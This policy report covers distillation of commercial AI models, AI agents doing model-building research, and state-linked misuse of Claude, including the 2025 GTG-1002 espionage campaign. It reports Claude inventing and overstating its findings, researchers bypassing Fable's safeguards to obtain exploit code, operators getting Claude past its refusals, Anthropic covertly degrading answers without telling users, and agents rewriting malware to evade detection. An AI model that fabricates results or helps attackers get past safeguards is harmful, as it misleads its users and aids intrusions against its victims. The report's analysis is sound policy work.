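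Anthropic has therefore built classifiers to detect these patterns in its traffic, including repeated attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. It has also tightened identity checks for its education, security research and start-up programmes. Pattern detection should work best against large campaigns. It can also flag honest customers whose traffic is repetitive, such as a statistics office that runs the same prompt on a hundred thousand survey forms.

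Companies can detect more distillation by pooling what they know. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation that breaks their terms, according to Music Business Worldwide, though Anthropic thinks antitrust rules make this harder than it should be. In an April memo, the White House said it had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China, and planned to share it with the developers, PC Gamer reported.

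A provider that suspects distillation can leave the account open and limit what the distiller learns from it. In February Anthropic said it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, but it gave no details. A provider could send suspect requests to a weaker model, whose answers would teach a student model less, or it could alter the answers, as in the experiments above. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's method works on one request at a time, and they intend the distiller to believe the answers are normal.

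This should worry a government that has permission to use a commercial model to produce training data. If the provider's software flagged the government's requests by mistake, the government might receive worse data and find out only when its own model turned out badly. It would be sensible to agree on the work with the provider beforehand and to test a small student model before paying for a large data set.

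### Contracts and proposed laws

The main legal limit on distillation is the provider's contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) pointed out in February that the dispute over distillation is partly about what counts as standard industry practice. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, alleging that it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude. Anthropic argues that this was fair use.

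For a government, much depends on what counts as "competing". A small model that a ministry trained to sort its own letters would hardly compete with Anthropic, but a national language model that the state offered to every business in the country probably would. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a drafting model for internal use that lets a ministry cancel its Claude subscription. Chatham House suggests that middle powers look into distillation. To carry it out, they would therefore need the provider's written permission or a teacher model whose licence allows it.

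A contract also does little against a company that opened its accounts fraudulently in another country. In its June letter Anthropic asked Congress to help American developers share information about threats, close loopholes in the chip controls, and penalise Chinese laboratories responsible for distillation attacks. Existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. The administration could also use sanctions and trade blacklisting, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amount to intellectual property theft.

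American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu the same month. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that Washington can stop distillation. Moonshot's reported behaviour gives his view some support. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers became harder to get, the company began distilling from Google's and Meta's models, according to the person who spoke to Reuters. Google has an information-sharing agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Meta isn't among the companies named in it.

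## Using AI agents to do model-building research

Besides using Claude's answers as training material, a customer can run Claude as an agent to do some of the work of training a model. An agent is a model with software that lets it run programs, read the results and decide what to try next, often for hours. A government short of machine-learning engineers might therefore hope to make up the shortage with agents it runs through an API.

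Most of the impressive evidence that AI agents can do model-building research comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents and measured their work inside their own companies. Agents did much worse in an independent test, partly because the task was of a different kind.

### Work an agent can take on

The hypothetical ministry in Section 1 could download an open-weight model and train it to draft intelligence assessments. Someone would first have to match thousands of old assessments with their source material and remove duplicates. They would also have to write the training code, restart the job when it crashes, and build a test from cases the model hasn't seen. AI agents can attempt all of these tasks, but they do some better than others.

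AI agents seem to be good at diagnosing crashes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days.

Agents can also help to train a model. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. That is close to what the ministry wants. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page report on the models' testing doesn't mention this help.

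### Measurements from inside the companies

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version that passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't measure how much faster real training would run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of code that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. A ministry using well-made public training software would probably gain little from this.

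In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, with computing costs of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

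Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its everyday work Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At the next level, AI would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with nobody involved. Claude hasn't reached that level in any of the work measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic built the index behind the 26 per cent figure from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't easily check it.

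OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a better idea of how much help agents need. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

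By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly notes that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Many governments could afford the agent time. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of it a day at API prices. At that rate, a team of twenty working 220 days a year would use about $2.6 million a year. The heaviest tenth of users each spent more than $7,000 a day, which would bring the same team's annual cost to about $31 million.

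All these figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit if customers think their agents are good. Some are also just opinions. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The private evaluator METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

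Even if the figures are accurate, a ministry shouldn't expect to match them. Anthropic's agents work alongside some of the world's best machine-learning engineers, in a code base built for training frontier models. A ministry's agents would have only the engineers and code that the ministry could provide.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that no program could score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and separate credits for processors to run experiments on. Researchers who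 had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was fine. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, though the researchers had to patch one software bug.

Their judgement was much worse. In the data project, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy. An automated reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, often for reasons the human reviewers later gave, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half their Claude budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed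 in much the same way on the data project, except that it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The study's core team acknowledges that it includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some. Still, reviewer bias can't easily explain a conclusion that doesn't follow from the experiments.

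Two researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, helped to set up this study's personas question and review the agent's paper. They were testing what agents can do, not using them to build a model.

The rejections are compatible with the companies' results. Claude did best when someone had set the goal and a program could measure progress towards it, which is true of much of the ministry's project. With a good automatic test of draft assessments, an agent could try a hundred ways of training the model and keep the best. But someone has to notice if the test rewards the wrong thing or the training examples are badly chosen. Poorly chosen data was a major fault in both rejected papers, and Kirgis and colleagues cite another group's fine-tuning experiment with the same problem.

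Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. On these figures, an agent's advice would help a weak team more than a strong one, but a weak team would also find it harder to spot bad advice.

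### Which shortages an API removes

AI agents used through an API could relieve most of a ministry's shortage of programmers. The ministry would still need a few people who understand model training well enough to direct the agents and catch their mistakes, and these are the people AI companies pay the most to hire.

Those few people also limit how fast the work goes. Suppose programming takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55 per cent as long as before, so it is less than twice as fast. At Anthropic, agents already write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

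API fees cover running the agent on the provider's machines, but not the computing power to train a model. The ministry has to find its own processors for that, just as the two NeurIPS projects needed separate credits. This expense is minor for fine-tuning, as Section 3 showed, but enormous for a frontier model, and the final training run is only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. They cite similar ratios for Chinese companies. If the same ratio applied to DeepSeek's V3, its $5.6 million training run would imply roughly $50 million of experiments. Agents may increase spending on experiments because they make it easy to start more of them.

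The same paper also estimates that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model, so even if agents cost nothing and replaced every researcher, about two-thirds of the cost would remain.

Agents might invent training methods that need less computing, but a small developer would probably gain less from them than a large one. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that improved methods have made pre-training about 2.5 times more efficient each year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to a gain of about 98 times for the frontier developer and less than 8 times for the small one.

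Agents can help with data by cleaning a ministry's records and writing extra training examples, but they can't supply records the ministry doesn't have. For work on intercepts, the agent would have to run on the classified network, where the model may be old. Los Alamos, for example, has o3. A month after o3 came out, Claude was achieving only a threefold speed-up on Anthropic's training-code task.

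### Limits on the best agents

A provider can also stop its best agents from doing this work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with "frontier LLM development". The passage quoted by Willison (2026) lists pre-training systems, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design as examples. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was that unrestricted help might speed up developers who lack safeguards to match their models' risks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets this as worry about rivals, especially in China. But the quoted restriction applies to the type of work, whoever the customer is, so a friendly government's national model programme could face the same limits.

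Anthropic at first hid the limits by letting Fable still answer but making it less effective without telling the user. After an outcry, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible. According to a notice quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of its traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. A ministry fine-tuning an open-weight model might never notice, but a state trying to pre-train a frontier model would very likely be affected, and could also break the contract's ban on building competing models.

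### Whether the leading developers pull away

A developer can use each new model to help build the next one. If that process became strong enough, a government using last year's model could fall far behind very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close it is. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model this happens when

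r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here r, estimated at about 1, is how fast training methods improve relative to the growth in research effort. The 6.5, which comes from past models, relates more efficient training to higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do. The unknown is e, the proportional increase in research effort that a developer gets from a model one point higher on the index. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

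To estimate e, the authors used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported while Claude's score rose by 16 points. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, each point was worth around 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold of 15 per cent a point would have required a more than ninefold gain. The authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would put the threshold further away. But they also think each point is worth more than it used to be, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

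A government that rents its agents doesn't have this loop. Improving its own model doesn't improve the agents it rents, which get better only when the developer releases a new version. To create the loop, the government would have to run its agents on weights that it holds and can retrain. For nearly every government, that means using an open-weight model, which is weaker than the best models it can rent.

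## A state-sponsored group using ordinary accounts

The agencies in Sections 2 to 4 negotiated their access with the developers. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state ran a spying campaign through Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many accounts the group had or how it got them, but nothing suggests that it had special terms. The campaign is therefore a good test of whether a hostile state needs negotiated access to get useful work from a frontier model.

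### The 2025 campaign

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. In a shorter announcement, the company assesses "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

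People chose the targets and built the software that ran the attacks. Claude surveyed the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote and ran attack code, collected passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. According to Anthropic, people had to step in at perhaps four to six points per hacking campaign, for example to approve the move from surveying a network to breaking in.

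Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but it hasn't explained how it counted. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which would put the human share of the time at around 4 per cent, so the estimate probably measures something other than time. The shorter announcement applies the same percentage to the whole campaign, which seems to overstate Claude's share, since people chose the targets and built the software. A day later, Anthropic corrected the announcement's claim of thousands of requests per second. The peak was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

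Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic doesn't say how long this took. Checking matters in espionage because an intelligence service that relies on an invented document may be worse off than if it had none.

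### Software in place of fine-tuning

The group didn't change Claude's weights. It turned a general coding model into a tool for espionage by writing software around it.

A language model on its own only takes in and returns text. It can't connect to a network or keep information from one session to the next. The group's software filled these gaps. When Claude wrote a command, a program ran it on another computer and returned the result as text. Another program divided large jobs among several copies of Claude, recorded each one's progress, and waited for a person's approval at set points. Claude's notes went into files, so a later session could resume work from days before. Most of the attack tools were free programs that security testers commonly use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite independent analysts who found the tools unsophisticated and thought that only the coordination and the volume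 of work were new.

The same method works for lawful purposes. The hypothetical ministry in Section 1 could write a program that gives Claude the source material for one assessment at a time, asks a second copy to criticise the draft, and sends back any draft that lacks a confidence level. The ministry would get assessments in its house format without supplying training examples.

Software like this can replace fine-tuning when the model already has the necessary skills and lacks only information, tools, memory or a fixed procedure. Unlike the adapters in Section 3, it can also be reused when the model changes. The ministry could connect its program to a new model, or to another company's, in an afternoon. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a China-linked espionage group that used a switching program to send requests to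 Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. If one provider bans such a group, the group can keep using the other two.

Software built around a model is less useful when the model lacks a skill. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which tested public models on a simulated attack against a company network. The best models completed more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. They did much worse at work for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The ministry's program also couldn't correct Claude's erratic confidence levels or remove its trained refusals. The Chinese group got Claude to cooperate despite those refusals, but a ministry that needs dependable answers would still want fine-tuning or a custom version.

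The campaign was use, not training-adjacent work, under the definition in Section 1, because it produced neither a changed model nor material for making one. The group did obtain detailed records of Claude at work, which it could in principle use to train its own model, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it has done so.

### How Anthropic found the group

The group's activity went on long enough to set off Anthropic's detection systems. Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as they identified them and using Claude to go through the data. Anthropic informed the authorities, other companies in the industry and, where it thought appropriate, the organisations under attack. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier.

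Claude ran on Anthropic's side of the connection, so the investigators could study the group's requests, the material its software sent back, and the timing. They concluded, for instance, that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person, because it took in far more data than it wrote.

This made the group much more exposed than the Pentagon, whose prompts Anthropic can't see. A hostile intelligence service that uses ordinary accounts gives an American company a record of whom it is attacking and some of what it has stolen. That may harm the service more than losing the accounts, which it can replace.

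Still, Anthropic found the group only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. It also has evidence that the group had passed its access to some of these networks to other teams for longer-term spying, and closing a Claude account does not end that access.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the internet addresses or file signatures that would have let other defenders search for the group. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so it can't tell how much the group relied on other models.

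Anthropic also didn't publish its evidence for the attribution. Its 2025 report describes a well-resourced, professional operation on a scale typical of states. But its September 2026 threat report warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what once took a well-funded team. The 2026 report also calls the 2025 campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, though that may just be looser wording. If the attribution rested mainly on the campaign's scale, it is weaker than "high confidence" suggests. Account details or information from a government could make it much stronger, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it had either.

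Anthropic stood to gain from the disclosure, since the report recommends AI for cyber defence. But it also had to admit that its product had carried out break-ins and made up some of the results, which could damage its reputation. The basic account is probably accurate, but the percentage and the attribution deserve more caution.

### State-linked users from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first reports on state-linked users in February 2024. The reports described groups tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. OpenAI closed the accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski consider most documented misuse before 2025 to be this kind of assistance.

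That had begun to change by the time Anthropic published its findings. Eight days earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had reported that attackers were using malware that relies on AI to alter its behaviour as it runs. The older uses continued. In February 2026, Google reported that state-backed groups from China, Iran and North Korea were using Gemini, largely to research targets and prepare phishing messages, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

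By September 2026, Anthropic was finding GTG-1002's working method among every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and a lone activist. Its main case involving a state was a Russian-speaking operation that it connected to the group Midnight Blizzard. According to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks*, the US government has linked Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the code until it was no longer detected. The public evidence is better than for GTG-1002, because Anthropic published technical traces and Microsoft had already described, in July, one of the group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi.

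Other cases in the September report look more like office work. Anthropic believes a Chinese municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau used Claude to help produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual for the procedure. In Iran, two units linked to security agencies had 16 accounts between them and used Claude to build parts of a shared system for keeping files on individuals.

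The Chinese police case suggests that a state with its own models may still want access to someone else's. China has several capable developers, yet its officials apparently went to the trouble of using an American model that they weren't allowed to have and that could expose their work to an American company. Individual employees may have preferred Claude, but the bureau's manual suggests that the practice went beyond one person's choice.

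Anthropic is less sure about who was behind some of the other Chinese operations. It assesses with low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security ran one that tracked and tried to recruit Uyghurs in Syria, and with medium confidence that a contractor ran another that monitored public opinion. A third group attacked about fifty organisations and used Claude to search security products for unknown flaws. Anthropic traced it to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, two of them undergraduates, but did not name a state sponsor.

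The September report also describes work close to model training. Developers in Russia, apparently freelancers, used Claude to build software for a military drone swarm, including a small language model to run on the drones, and rented processors for training models. Anthropic doesn't link them to a government agency, but an agency could use an ordinary account in the same way.

OpenAI and Google have continued to close accounts. OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts that ran an influence operation using VPNs, which hide a user's location, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026). Google disabled the assets of a China-linked espionage group that was trying to use Gemini to design an automated attack system.

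In September Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. In November it reported finding one that wrote and launched attacks on web applications without human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The system used several frontier models as well as models running locally. Its configuration file had comments in Russian, which is no evidence that a state was behind it.

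A hostile state with ordinary accounts can get a lot out of the models on general sale, but it can't count on the early access that American and British testers have. Apart from the distillation case in Section 5, all the misuse that Anthropic reported in September involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. A group of Russian-speaking criminals tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

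### What account monitoring can't reach

A provider can close only the accounts it connects to an attacker, and some attackers use other people's accounts. The lone activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Help Net Security describes underground shops that resell stolen access to models. A state could steal or buy access too, though a sudden jump in the owner's bill might reveal the theft.

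Account monitoring does not help when the attacker runs the model itself. Google has tracked a group it calls UNC6508, whose targets match China's strategic interests. Gizmodo reports that the group ran an open-source model on cloud computers belonging to organisations it had broken into, which avoided the trail that a commercial model would leave. The owners of those computers might still notice the extra load. If a state ran the model on its own machines, outsiders could not examine the requests or the machines' records, but the state would have to use a less capable model than the best closed ones.

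A state can also use a commercial model to build a system that later runs without that model. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, had used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. It runs on the service's premises with local models. When Anthropic banned the consultant, he lost Claude's help with further development, but the platform kept working.

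This arrangement is practical for a state that expects to lose its access, because it needs the stronger commercial model only while it is building the system, and a weaker local model may be good enough to run it. Anthropic learned about Lakana 360 because the consultant wrote the software with Claude. If he had used a local model for that too, Anthropic would have had no account to close.

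## The June 2026 order to cut off foreign users

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models at once, regardless of how they used the models. When Anthropic itself closes an account, it has usually found someone misusing it. The department withdrew the order after eighteen days, before any court had ruled on it.

### From launch to withdrawal

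Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported the findings to the government (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

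At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered any foreign national, in or outside the United States, including the company's own staff. The legal definition of a foreign person also includes organisations not incorporated in the United States, so the order would cover a foreign ministry too. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that refusing could have led to prosecution.

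Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after a third letter withdrew the controls on both models. Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

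Anthropic made concessions to get this result. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for testing. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the withdrawal letter lets Commerce reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

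HSF Kramer also noticed that Anthropic had updated its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. For foreign governments, this may be the most important change. The June order also cut off American customers, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic can identify foreign users next time, it could comply without cutting off Americans, and the pressure to settle would come mostly from abroad.

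### The two legal grounds

The letter cites section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. But the same section requires consultation between agencies and public notice. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether he had followed that process and, if he hadn't, what allowed him to skip it.

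The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under the Act. It lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a company to get a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. BIS can do this by sending the company an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. It has used such letters before, for example to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.

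The second ground fits the order poorly, since it concerns a short list of countries and the order covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual support to the fear about foreign intelligence services. The firm knows of no precedent, though, for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that fear.

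Commerce could defend the wider scope on practical grounds. Chinese developers allegedly opened tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts with Anthropic (Section 5), so they could probably have evaded a ban on Chinese users alone. This is a fair argument for stricter account checks, but a much weaker one for barring Anthropic's Canadian engineers or a British government tester, whose identities the company already knows.

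### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose an official in Ottawa asks Fable to check some code. The request goes to a data centre in the United States, the model generates an answer there, and the text goes back to Ottawa while the model's weights stay in the data centre. If this exchange isn't an export, Commerce had no power to require a licence for it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, or any access to the running model. Export law fits weights best, because whoever has them can run the model. But a control on weights wouldn't affect the official in Ottawa, who never receives them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

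A control on access conflicts with the government's earlier advice. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, as long as the supplier transfers no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

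Those opinions predate models that can write an attack on request, so BIS could argue that they don't settle the matter. BIS would still have to explain what it thinks the user receives.

For foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in America as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using Fable involves a release. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release unless it reveals the technology, and Fable users don't see its weights, architecture or source code.

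Commerce might argue that users can recover some of the technology through distillation. The essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every answer from a model a release.

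The comparison is a good one, although distillation is more than a possibility, since the campaigns in Section 5 allegedly involved hundreds of millions of exchanges. But distillation passes on only some of Claude's skills and none of its weights, so treating it as a release of the model would require a very broad reading of the law.

Commerce could instead treat dangerous answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some answers, such as one that helps to build a cyberweapon. On this theory, the government could control a working exploit but would have trouble controlling a translation of a fisheries report. The June letter instead named the two models, and did not specify any dangerous answers or controlled items that those answers would help to make.

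The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, is further evidence against the order. The bill would give BIS power over foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. As WilmerHale points out, BIS had itself argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The bill isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already has. Taken with the advisory opinions, though, it suggests that an ordinary exchange with a model in an American data centre probably wasn't an export under the law as it stood in June.

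No judge has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the models were informational materials, which another federal law protects from some trade restrictions. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, according to Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, which restored access to its models quickly but left the government able to use the same legal theory in another letter.

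### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration had tried to control copies of models. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, required a licence to send any country the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used for comparison in Section 3. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

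King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that organisations based in 18 allied countries and partners could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them under strict security conditions. The department would normally refuse licences to organisations based elsewhere. A French organisation could therefore have hosted a copy of a leading model, while one in Singapore would probably have been refused a licence. Both could have kept using the model through an API.

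If someone abroad used advanced American chips to fine-tune a controlled model, the rule also controlled the new weights, so it covered fine-tuning that a compute threshold alone would miss. A ministry that had adapted a leading closed model to its own language would have needed American permission, or an exemption, to give the result to a neighbouring country.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that BIS formally repealed it only on 19 November 2026, when it removed the entry for model weights from its control list. The regulations therefore still contained an unenforced control on weights in June 2026. Commerce did not use it and instead restricted API access, where its legal position was weaker.

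Even after the repeal, it could be risky for an American company to send its best weights to any other country. Commerce could write another is-informed letter, and unlike last time, the weights would be leaving the country.

### The case for the order

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused.

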